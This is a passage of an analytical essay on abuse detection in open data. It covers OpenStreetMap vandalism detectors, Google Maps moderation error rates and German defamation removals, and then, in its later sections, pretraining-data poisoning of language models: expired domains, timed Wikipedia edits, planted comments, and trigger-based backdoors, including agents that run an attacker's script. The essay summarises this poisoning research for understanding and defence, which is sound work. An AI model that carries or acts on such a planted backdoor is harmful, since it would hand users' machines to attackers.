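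Attackers can also corrupt labels taken from reverts. Anyone with an account can revert an honest edit and write "vandalism" in the comment, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to flag honest edits. Tempelmeier and Demidova assume that nobody had done this, since OpenStreetMap had no automatic detector to mislead. That assumption was sensible for 2014 to 2019, but it would no longer be safe once OpenStreetMap relied on such a detector.

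### Checked copies

A company that uses OpenStreetMap can also check a copy of the map before showing it to anyone. Facebook, now Meta, published its own checked copy, the Daylight Map Distribution, from March 2020 to November 2024. In a talk about the project, the Facebook engineer Wasserman said the goal was a copy of the whole map with no harmful edits. Facebook used the detector with user embeddings to check Daylight.

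*Map Validation at Facebook* (Yunzhi, 2021) reports that Facebook's mapping team fixed more than 360 cases of vandalism and 16 of profanity in the names of objects. Software flagged the names, and the team decided what to do about each one. The team also repaired over 122,000 objects with ordinary faults, such as roads that crossed rivers without a bridge. Honest mistakes clearly made up most of the work, although the numbers are not a fair sample because different tools found the two kinds of problem.

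Yunzhi's examples led to an argument about a road called Pikachu Pass. Facebook had removed the name because its software flags Pokémon terms. A mapper whose student had added the road objected that the name might be genuine, and drove out to ask the landowner. The mapper learned that a strip for turning tractors had once run through the field but no longer existed, and decided to delete the road. The name was probably a student's joke or mistake, but by removing only the name, Facebook had left a road on the map that did not exist. Another commenter pointed out that some rude names are real, such as Oh Shit Corner on the Dalton Highway. A third had found a Facebook repair that seemed to have restored a fake name, perhaps because the team had compared the map with an outdated copy.

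Facebook had a simpler method for famous places. Release notes from Daylight Map Distribution (2022) describe a curated library of major map features, meant to keep prominent places free of errors and vandalism. It should catch edits such as a false name for New York. In October 2023, after months of scripted attacks on Russian place names, Daylight Map Distribution (2023) reported removing a large amount of vandalism from around the world, giving as its example a false name on the Lower Tsaritsinskiy pond.

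Meta stopped publishing Daylight because it was switching to data from the Overture Maps Foundation, which it had set up with other companies in late 2022. According to Meta's *Sunsetting Daylight* (2024), Overture was already using Daylight's validation processes. The mapping company Esri made the same switch for its base map in late 2024.

Overture combines OpenStreetMap with more than 200 other sources, so it can compare them and look into a building that appears in only one. OpenStreetMap's volunteers mostly lack this way of checking. Overture Maps Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions such comparisons, along with logical checks and feedback from users of its members' maps, but gives no figures for how much vandalism they catch. Since June 2026, Overture has also used signals from its members to update whether American businesses are still open, and has refreshed 8.5 million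 entries so far. These signals provide evidence from outside the map, which detectors trained on edit histories don't have.

Checking map data delays its release. In *Plans for more frequent data releases*, Rabel asked Overture in 2026 why edits took so long to appear. The December 17, 2025 release contained OpenStreetMap data from November 30, and the next release came out on January 21, so an edit made on December 1 had to wait about 50 days. A staff member replied that for buildings and most of the background map, Overture freezes its copy of OpenStreetMap three Saturdays before a release and spends a week fixing problems. For administrative areas, it takes the data when a monitor called OSM Nightwatch shows that the map is stable. If staff then find a problem, they correct it in OpenStreetMap and start again. MapTiler, which also supplies maps based on OpenStreetMap, spends three to four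 weeks on checks and another week or two on processing.

These delays give volunteers time to repair errors in OpenStreetMap before a release. Overture gets those repairs if it starts again from OpenStreetMap, but not if it works from a frozen copy, unless its staff find the same problems themselves. If a false building was in the November 30 copy and passed the checks, as the false name for New York did at Mapbox, it would have stayed in Overture's latest release for five weeks, even if a volunteer had deleted it from OpenStreetMap on December 1.

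### Language models

Wikipedia and Wikidata already have vandalism detectors based on language models. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) describes one that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained in 47 languages to predict which Wikipedia edits volunteers will revert. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a single multilingual detector for Wikidata, which receives about ten edits a second. The team wanted to check every edit on ordinary processors, which ruled out most large language models. They also stress that a detector must not unfairly target newcomers, because those whose first edits are reverted are less likely to come back.

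No comparable detector for OpenStreetMap seems to have appeared yet, although Google now uses Gemini to screen changes to place names on its own map. Volume should be less of an obstacle than it is for Wikidata, since Mapbox's 70,000 changes a day come to less than one a second. A language model could read the new names that Ovid ignores, in many languages, and might well distinguish slurs from legitimate labels. It would have much less evidence when somebody reverses a one-way street or invents an unnamed building. Comparing new buildings with aerial photographs, as the OSMWatchman team suggested, would expose the invented building, but somebody might still have to check the street sign in person.

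## What do false positives cost?

The precision of a detector depends on three numbers. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $d$ the detector's recall, and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of honest listings that it flags). Out of all listings, a share $\pi d$ is abusive and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ is honest and flagged, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of abusive listings and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 listings in each of several American trades, using the base rates that Huang and colleagues measured.

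| Listings | Base rate | Fakes flagged | Honest listings flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion and shopping | 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Lawyers, accountants and other professionals | 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| All trades together | 0.4% | 380 | 996 | 28% |
| Contractors other than locksmiths | 0.7% | 665 | 993 | 40% |
| Taxis, limousines and travel agents | 1.5% | 1,425 | 985 | 59% |
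| Locksmiths | 42.7% | 40,565 | 573 | 99% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Dividing flagged fakes by flagged honest listings shows why the results differ so much:

$$\frac{\text{flagged fakes}}{\text{flagged honest listings}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a listing is abusive by 95. The flag is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one listing in 96 is abusive. Among the trades in the table, only travel and locksmiths exceed that rate.

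Even if the detector caught every fake, its precision across all trades would rise only from 28% to 29%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 43%. To reach 90% precision, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest listing in 2,400.

A second check on the flagged listings works much better than the first, because 28% of the flagged listings are abusive, compared with 0.4% of all listings. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 361 fakes and about 10 honest businesses would fail both, for a precision of 97%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, because an honest plumber who works from home and uses an internet phone number may look suspicious to both checks for the same reasons.

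### What a flag should lead to

How much precision is enough depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Let $W$ be the harm of suspending an honest business and $L$ the harm of leaving a fake one on the map. Suspending flagged listings does more good than harm only if

$$\text{precision} > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a plumber $5,000 in lost work, and a fake listing would cost its victims $1,000 before someone else caught it. Google should then suspend flagged listings only if its precision is above 83%, and only the locksmith row in the table meets that threshold. If Google instead asked the owner for a new video, which might take $50 worth of time, the threshold would fall to about 5%, and every row would meet it. These dollar amounts are invented, but any realistic ones would favour asking before suspending.

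### The honest locksmith

The table also gives a reason to concentrate scrutiny where abuse is common. Reviewers would find far more fakes in an hour of checking flagged locksmiths than in an hour of checking flagged dress shops, and would waste fewer honest owners' time. But if Google ran the detector only on locksmiths, an honest locksmith would face a 1% risk of false accusation that an honest florist would not, because other locksmiths cheat.

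The locksmith would also have more trouble clearing their name. The detector flags about 71 fake locksmiths for every honest one, so a reviewer will soon expect any locksmith who appeals to be lying. The reviewer should presume the opposite when a dress shop appeals, since about ten in eleven flagged dress shops are honest.

Cruder rules would hurt honest locksmiths much more. If Google suspended every locksmith with an internet phone number, it would catch nine in ten fakes but also suspend a third of honest locksmiths, and only about two-thirds of the suspensions would be correct. Across all American trades, 69% of abusive listings with phone numbers used internet numbers, compared with 11% of legitimate ones. At the overall rate of abuse, only about 2.5% of the suspensions under the same rule would be correct.

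Checking some trades more closely than others can also distort the figures used to justify doing so. If Hawkins was right that Google suspended locksmiths more readily than other trades, using the 42.7% to decide where to look next would widen the gap between them. An operator could guard against this by also checking a small random sample of listings in every trade.

### Sharing an address or a phone number

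Google could not ban shared addresses without removing many honest businesses, even though abusers used such addresses much more often. A quarter of the abusive American listings that passed the postcard check did so at an address with ten or more listings, compared with 1% of legitimate listings. But 66.2% of the listings at addresses used by between 11 and 100 listings were not abusive. Many were probably tenants of ordinary office buildings, since 3.3% of legitimate lawyers, accountants and other professionals had used an address that popular. Listings were almost all abusive only at addresses used by more than 100 of them.

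With a base rate of 0.4%, the formula gives a precision of about 9% for those shared-address figures, but a third of the listings at addresses shared by 11 to 100 listings were abusive. The difference probably comes from how the study counted. The 0.4% is the abusive share on an average day, and a fake that survives for a week or two appears in few daily counts. The address figures count every listing created in sixteen months, including the short-lived ones. By the same reasoning, a check on new registrations should be more precise than the same check on existing listings, because fakes make up a larger share of the new ones.

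Phone numbers behave differently. A listing that shared its number with 99 others had a 26.9% chance of being abusive, and the most widely shared numbers belonged mostly to legitimate chains, whose outlets often publish one central number. A rule that treated heavy sharing as proof of fraud would remove hotel chains and leave the Premium Home Service network, with its 7,600 numbers, mostly untouched. (An annotator who often disagrees with the majority may be a saboteur, or may just have different taste.)

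### Suspended businesses

Nobody outside Google knows how many honest businesses it suspends. Samantaray reports that in 2025 Google removed over 13 million profiles as fake and restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts, but gives no error rate for either. If 1% of the removed profiles belonged to honest businesses, Google wrongly removed more than 130,000 profiles.

Huang and colleagues did not measure wrongful suspensions either. They assumed there were very few because honest owners had had time to appeal. But an appeal corrects a mistake only if the owner notices the suspension, understands it and wins. The study also defines a listing as abusive if Google had ever suspended it, which would include businesses that had appealed successfully, though the researchers may have used only each listing's status on the day of the snapshot.

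Losing a listing can ruin a small business, as it did for the Minnesota plumber Jeff Arney when a hijacker took his. A mistaken suspension would also have made him hard to find. When Google required advanced verification in San Diego, it may have made honest plumbers who ignored the request hard to find too.

### Two million complaints

More is known about Google's mistakes in Europe, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report twice a year on how they moderate content, including how many decisions they reverse. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers January to June 2025, when Google took 43.3 million actions on its own initiative against content on Maps, more than 99% of them after automated detection. Google received 2.17 million complaints about its decisions on Maps in that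 period, almost all from people whose content or account it had acted against.

Google reversed 1,301,179 of these decisions and upheld 814,957, so people who got a ruling won 61% of the time. The rate was 63% in the second half of 2024, according to Google's *EU DSA Report*. Across all platforms, users have won 30% of 165 million appeals since the law took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

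It would be wrong to conclude that 61% of Google's removals on Maps are mistakes. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to complain, so complaints come disproportionately from people with a good case. Reversals amounted to only about 3% of all the actions Google took, but 3% is not the error rate either, because many people never complain. Some do not notice that a review has disappeared, and others do not think it is worth arguing about. (The author of a web page that a dataset filter drops never even finds out.)

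Suppose Google reversed every mistake that somebody complained about and nothing else. If $e$ is the share of its actions that were mistakes and $a$ is the share of wronged people who complained, then $e \times a \approx 3\%$. The same published figures would fit any of these cases:

| Share of wronged people who complain | Share of Google's actions that were mistakes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
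| 10% | 30% |

In practice, appeal outcomes are an imperfect measure of false positives. Google says it may reverse a decision because the person supplied new information, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable at the time. Appeals can also be decided wrongly, so that a fraudster wins or an honest person loses. The total for Maps covers reviews, photographs and edits, and some of the complaints decided in one half-year concerned removals from the previous one.

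In the first half of 2025, Google overturned 71% of the automated Google Shopping decisions whose appeals it had finished reviewing. Appeals were so rare that these reversals made up less than 0.05% of all its automated decisions there.

People who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. In the first half of 2025, these bodies received 329 eligible complaints about Maps and ruled on 58, with a median wait of 92 days. They reversed Google's decision in 46 cases, partly reversed it in one and upheld it in 11. The rulings are not binding, and Google reported that it had implemented none of those against it. Forty-six cases are far too few, and too carefully chosen by the people who brought them, to support conclusions about ordinary decisions, but they suggest that Google had rejected some valid complaints.

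### A random sample

A better way to find the error rate is to have people check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody complained about. Google does this for Maps. By its reviewers' judgement, 88% of automated decisions affecting users in the European Economic Area in the first half of 2025 were correct, down from 91% in the previous half-year. The fall may be due to chance, since the margin of error for the 88% runs from 81% to 92%. That range suggests the reviewers checked only about 140 decisions, if this was a simple random sample.

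Honest contributors could not work out how often Google blocks their contributions even from a precise accuracy figure, because accuracy combines two mistakes, blocking a good contribution and publishing a bad one. Suppose a fifth of all contributions break the rules. An accuracy of 88% could then mean that Google blocks nothing honest but publishes 60% of the bad material, or that it catches everything bad but also blocks 15% of honest contributions. The filter's precision, the share of blocked contributions that actually break the rules, would be 100% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

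Google also treats its content reviewers' judgments as correct. These reviewers can recognise an obscene photograph, but they often can't tell whether a complaint about cold soup came from someone who ate there.

The results by language are more informative, since some of the differences are too large to be chance. Accuracy was 93% for English and 94% for Greek, but only 76% for Irish and 72% for Maltese. Google listed no Maps moderators for Irish or Maltese, although its reviewers can use translation tools. The lack of moderators can't fully explain the low scores, because Bulgarian had none either and scored 88%. Still, someone contributing in Maltese was more likely to encounter a moderation error of some kind than someone contributing in English, a difference hidden by the average for all languages.

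### Reviews removed as defamation

Businesses can also get a review removed by complaining that it is illegal. People in the European Union sent Google 930,825 defamation notices about Maps in the first half of 2025, almost twice the 480,110 of the previous six months. These made up more than 99% of their legal notices about Maps. Google processed 616,632 of the legal notices about Maps without human involvement, up from 164,053, and typically acted within a day.

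Google removed about 1.6 million reviews for defamation in Germany in 2025 and 450 in the rest of the European Union, according to Berlin Consumer Centre figures cited in *How a Google Maps update exposes altered business ratings in Germany* (Krantz, 2026). Germany has less than a fifth of the Union's population, and a higher rate of defamation among its reviewers surely can't explain so large a difference.

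German law is the most likely explanation. A business can get a review removed without showing that it is false. If the business says it has no record of the reviewer as a customer, the courts generally order the platform to remove the review unless there is evidence to the contrary. Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany* explains that most defamation requests use this argument, and that a removal does not necessarily mean the business has proved anything.

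The procedure, as Krantz describes it, works like this:

1. The business fills in an online form, perhaps saying that it cannot find the reviewer among its customers.
2. Google takes the review down temporarily and contacts the reviewer.
3. The reviewer has a fairly short time to appeal, and may have to supply proof such as a receipt or photographs.
4. If the reviewer does not reply, as often happens, Google deletes the review for good.

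An honest customer who paid cash for lunch a year ago may have no proof of the visit. Even one who kept the receipt must care enough about the review to look for it. The business risks very little by disputing the review. In the first half of 2025, Google suspended only 67 users across all its services for repeatedly sending plainly unfounded legal notices, and a restaurant's claim that it doesn't recognise a customer's username rarely fits that description.

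Google's own error figures for these removals measure how well it applied a legal test that honest reviews can easily fail. It changed only 0.26% of its fully automated defamation removals after an appeal. In the previous half-year, its staff audited some automated notices and found that Google had processed every one correctly. But Google can process a notice correctly by deleting a review whose author did not answer, even if the review was a truthful account of a bad meal. The 0.26% is also hard to compare with the 61% for complaints about Maps in general, because a reviewer accused of defamation has to produce evidence that other complainants may not need.

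Deleting bad reviews can raise a rating considerably. If a restaurant has $n$ reviews with an average of $r$ stars and gets $k$ one-star reviews deleted, its new average is

$$\frac{rn-k}{n-k}.$$

Removing 100 one-star reviews from a restaurant with 1,000 reviews and an average of 4.2 would raise its average to almost 4.6. Someone who looks only at places rated 4.5 or higher would then see the restaurant.

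Krantz concludes that German businesses have been manipulating the system. Some almost certainly have, given the difference between Germany and its neighbours, but the figures don't show how many of the 1.6 million reviews were honest. Some came from competitors, extortionists and people who had never been there. The Philadelphia restaurants that received ransom reviews would have been much better off under the German procedure. When nobody can verify a review, the reviewer usually loses in Germany, whereas the restaurants lost in Philadelphia, at least until a newspaper called.

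Google can't change German law, so it now publishes how many reviews it removes for defamation. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* describes a notice on a business's profile that gives the number removed in the past 365 days as a range, such as "21 to 50 reviews". The count excludes reviews that Google restored on appeal or removed for breaking its own rules, and it doesn't affect the business's search ranking. In July 2026, ntv's *So oft lassen Bayerns Gastro und Hotels Bewertungen löschen* reported that some restaurants and hotels in a Bavarian sample had high counts.

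The notice about removed reviews gives businesses a reason not to delete every complaint, and it warns customers that a rating may be too good. It can also embarrass an innocent business, because a café that removed 30 fake reviews after an extortion attempt gets the same notice as one that removed 30 honest reviews.

### The software vendors' figures

Outside Germany, the main evidence that Google has been deleting more reviews comes from GMBapi.com, a company that sells software for managing them. *The Global Wave of Deleted Google Reviews* (2025) says that the company monitors tens of thousands of business locations, and that Google's automated moderation, mostly by Gemini, has become far more aggressive. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever* (2025) reports the company's findings that deletions rose significantly during 2025 and that five-star and one-star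 reviews were the most affected. In English-speaking countries, Google removed a disproportionate number of positive reviews.

This is weak evidence of false positives. The company benefits if business owners worry about disappearing reviews, and the locations it monitors are probably not typical. More importantly, it counted deletions without knowing which reviews were genuine. Fake reviews are often five-star reviews that a business has bought or one-star reviews meant to hurt a competitor, so a filter that got better at catching fakes would produce the same pattern. The company's finding that legal complaints in Germany lead to the removal of large numbers of negative reviews is much more credible because the official figures support it.

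### Newcomers who do not come back

False positives are a greater risk for a volunteer mapping project than for a commercial map, which can survive even if it annoys some of its reviewers. The volunteer project depends on newcomers becoming regular contributors, and its vandalism checks are most likely to flag newcomers.

The best-known study of the harm false positives do is *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, by Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013). The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia grew rapidly until 2007 and then began to fall. During the decline, other editors rejected more of the work of newcomers who were trying to help, and newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay. To check whether newcomers had become worse, the researchers had people judge the first edits of a sample from different years, separating those who were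 trying to help from the vandals. The share who were trying to help stayed fairly stable over the years of decline.

Halfaker and colleagues partly blamed Wikipedia's anti-vandalism tools. Programs such as Huggle show a volunteer a stream of suspicious edits and let them revert each one with a click. This deals with vandals efficiently, but a volunteer may also revert a beginner who forgot to cite a source and send them a standard warning. The study was observational, so some of the rejected newcomers might have left anyway. But the researchers judged the quality of the newcomers' edits separately, which let them rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the rejected newcomers were mostly vandals.

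Later research has mostly supported these findings. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated the parts of the analysis that it could on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia, and got similar results. The loss is also partly avoidable. In a controlled experiment on Wikipedia, *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on Newcomer Socialization and Retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018), newcomers invited to a friendly help forum were more likely to keep editing than those not invited.

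Automatic flags do not always make things worse for newcomers. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied a Wikipedia tool that marks probably damaging edits for volunteers. A flag made volunteers more likely to revert an edit, especially one by an established editor. Volunteers were apparently already suspicious of people without accounts or a reputation, and the flags made them check everyone else more closely. The effect on newcomers depends on what the detector uses as evidence. Ovid, the OpenStreetMap detector that relied heavily on each contributor's history, would probably make volunteers more suspicious of newcomers.

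There is much less evidence for OpenStreetMap itself. The closest is HeiGIT's study of the edit limit, which measures how many newcomers the limit would have affected but not whether they would have left. Most of those newcomers were probably honest, since the Data Working Group had blocked only about 9% of them for vandalism. Newcomers who hit the limit have to wait, which is presumably less discouraging than seeing a stranger delete an afternoon's work.

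Most of the contributors whom Neis questioned never replied. Some were vandals who had moved on, and others may have been beginners who were put off by a public question about their first edit and never logged in again. This loss of beginners is hard to measure because the project's records would look the same for both groups.

The usual measures of a detector understate how much its mistakes harm a volunteer project. Suppose 1,000 honest newcomers join each month and 10% of them become regular contributors. If reviewers wrongly revert one edit from each of 200 newcomers, and this halves those newcomers' chance of staying, the project gains 90 regular contributors a month instead of 100. A false-positive count would include the 200 mistaken reverts, each of which a mapper could undo in seconds, but not the years of work the ten lost contributors might have done, some of it checking other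 people's edits.

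## How can pretraining data be poisoned, and how little is enough?

Crawlers and filters leave out most web pages, so an attacker has a better chance of poisoning a dataset by changing content it is already certain to include. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to do this.

### Expired domains

Some datasets contain links instead of content. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image links with captions, and each developer who uses it downloads the images separately. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the name controls what the old links return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000). COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers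 spent collecting it.

The estimate assumes that the buyer holds the domains until a developer downloads the images, and that the developer does not check whether they have changed. The buyer cannot alter the captions, because they are part of the list. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten of them, logged the requests, and returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

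They also simulated the damage on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. An image-recognition model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time.

The researchers then looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one older dataset they found a single match, a speculator's domain that returned advertisements. In LAION-400M, most domains hosted at least one altered image, but none of the few thousand they sampled looked malicious. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale by 2022, though the sample could have missed a careful attacker with a handful of domains.

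Much of the text used to train language models is safe from this attack because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. The new owner of a domain can influence future crawls but not existing archives.

### Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers usually take Wikipedia from its official twice-monthly snapshots. Copying the English edition takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could forecast when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. In their data, roughly a third of reverts came more than an hour after the bad edit, so a well-timed edit could often still be in place when the article was copied. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles.

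The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history and made no edits of their own. They identified reverts by the wording of the comments and assumed that each one had undone the edit immediately before it. They also assumed that the attacker would try each article once, with the best timing that past data allowed, and that nobody would block the attacker's accounts.

The 6.5% is the share of malicious edits that would get into the snapshot if the attacker edited every article. Reaching it on the English Wikipedia would take millions of edits in about a day, and the researchers say that blocks and rate limits would probably prevent anything close to this. The estimate is more useful as the odds for a single edit, about one in 15. At those odds, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 corrupted articles into a snapshot.

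Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier targets because copying them takes less time and its timing is more regular. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The vulnerability estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

How much of a training dataset this could affect depends on the dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used one in which Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data, and worked out that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the total through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, the dataset behind *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. (A share of documents is not quite the same as a share of text, but that can hardly account for a sixtyfold difference.)

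### Comments on other people's pages

The Dolma 3 figure comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which studies a third route that reaches far more of the web. Many sites let readers post comments, and crawlers copy these along with the article. The researchers took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters.

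| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the text | 71.9% |
| The page passes tests for length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. But an attacker can see which pages take comments and ignore the rest, so the first row can be left out. The success rate is then about 4%, and 6,300 comments would be enough. The calculation assumes that every site accepts the comment, but many have spam protection that doesn't show in a stored copy. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

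Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they were useless for poisoning because their content never appeared in the extracted text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. This removed cruder poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims remained.

### A share of the data, or a number of documents?

Zhang and colleagues tried to plant four behaviours in models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 0.1% of which were poison. They then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into chatbots, first on example conversations and then on preferences between answers.

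| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger phrase? | After the clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private text the model was given | Yes | Persisted, most strongly in the larger models |
| Preferring one product to another, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

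The poisoned models in the last row may have failed because they were too weak to learn the behaviour. They could not answer a harmful request coherently even before safety training, so safety training does not explain the failure.

Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would be safer, because the same share would require more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents the same while the models and their datasets grew. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 such documents.

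They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had depended on their share of the training data instead of their number.

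| Parameters | Training tokens | Share supplied by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the data. Adding another billion pages of clean text does little to weaken what the model learns from the 250 poisoned documents, because none of those pages show what follows the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

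The number of poisoned documents mattered most in the team's other experiments too. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned finished chatbots (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Zhang and colleagues had failed to plant roughly the same compliance with harmful requests, so this result supports the idea that their models were too weak to learn it.

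Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining with 250 documents would survive realistic later training. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also planted only simple behaviours in pretraining, and their largest model was small by the standards of commercial chatbots. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that gibberish from a model with 13 billion parameters does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

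### More harmful behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that objection so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

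One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on computers at the AI company Anthropic without the attacker doing anything. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

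| Parameters | Folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. An average success rate of as little as 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. Even an 8% rate would be a serious problem for an agent that thousands of people use every day.

The most effective and least conspicuous poison was ordinary technical documents, such as notes on a software change, that described the malicious command as a routine step. Documents that imitated conversations between a user and an agent raised the largest model's rate with the folder path to only 3.2%. A filter for fake conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous documents.

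This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000. When the researchers used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. The 1.4% is a rough figure because the researchers did only one training run for each smaller amount, and the attack did slightly worse in one run that used more than 2,500 poisoned documents.

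Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results do not test Souly and colleagues' claim that the number of documents needed for a given behaviour hardly grows with the dataset. The results do show that 250 is not a general threshold. A complicated behaviour that has to survive further training may need thousands of times as many documents, and nobody has yet measured whether that larger number also stays constant as datasets grow.

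### Do larger models resist poison better?

In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they used comments to plant preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the planted choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on clean conversations, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model (65 million parameters) started with nearly the same bias but kept 7.4 points of it.

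This could be because plenty of honest text compares Boeing with Airbus, while nothing in the clean data mentions the agents' trigger. But Zhang and colleagues, who tested 100 comparisons to Graf and colleagues' three, found that planted preferences persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. I would not yet rely on model size as protection against planted opinions.

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, turned a backdoor too weak to detect into an effective one in both the open model Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens only if the planted behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. Downloading an attacker's script does not help an agent finish its task, which is probably why the same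 kind of training did not strengthen the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. An attempt to make Claude Haiku 4.5 favour a brand failed because its safety training had taught it to refuse such promotion.

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on 600 poisoned examples and up to 1,000 clean ones showed a planted persona at most 8.3% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for another. This happened only when the clean examples were the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data almost eliminated the persona. Nobody has shown anything similar in pretraining, where the clean data is extremely varied. Still, a developer who finds a batch of poisoned examples should not assume that adding more clean ones will fix the problem.

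### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly aims to poison training data by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect text that will sabotage their models. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism.

Poison Fountain wants to make models worse in general, which is a much bigger task than planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with various shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

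$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

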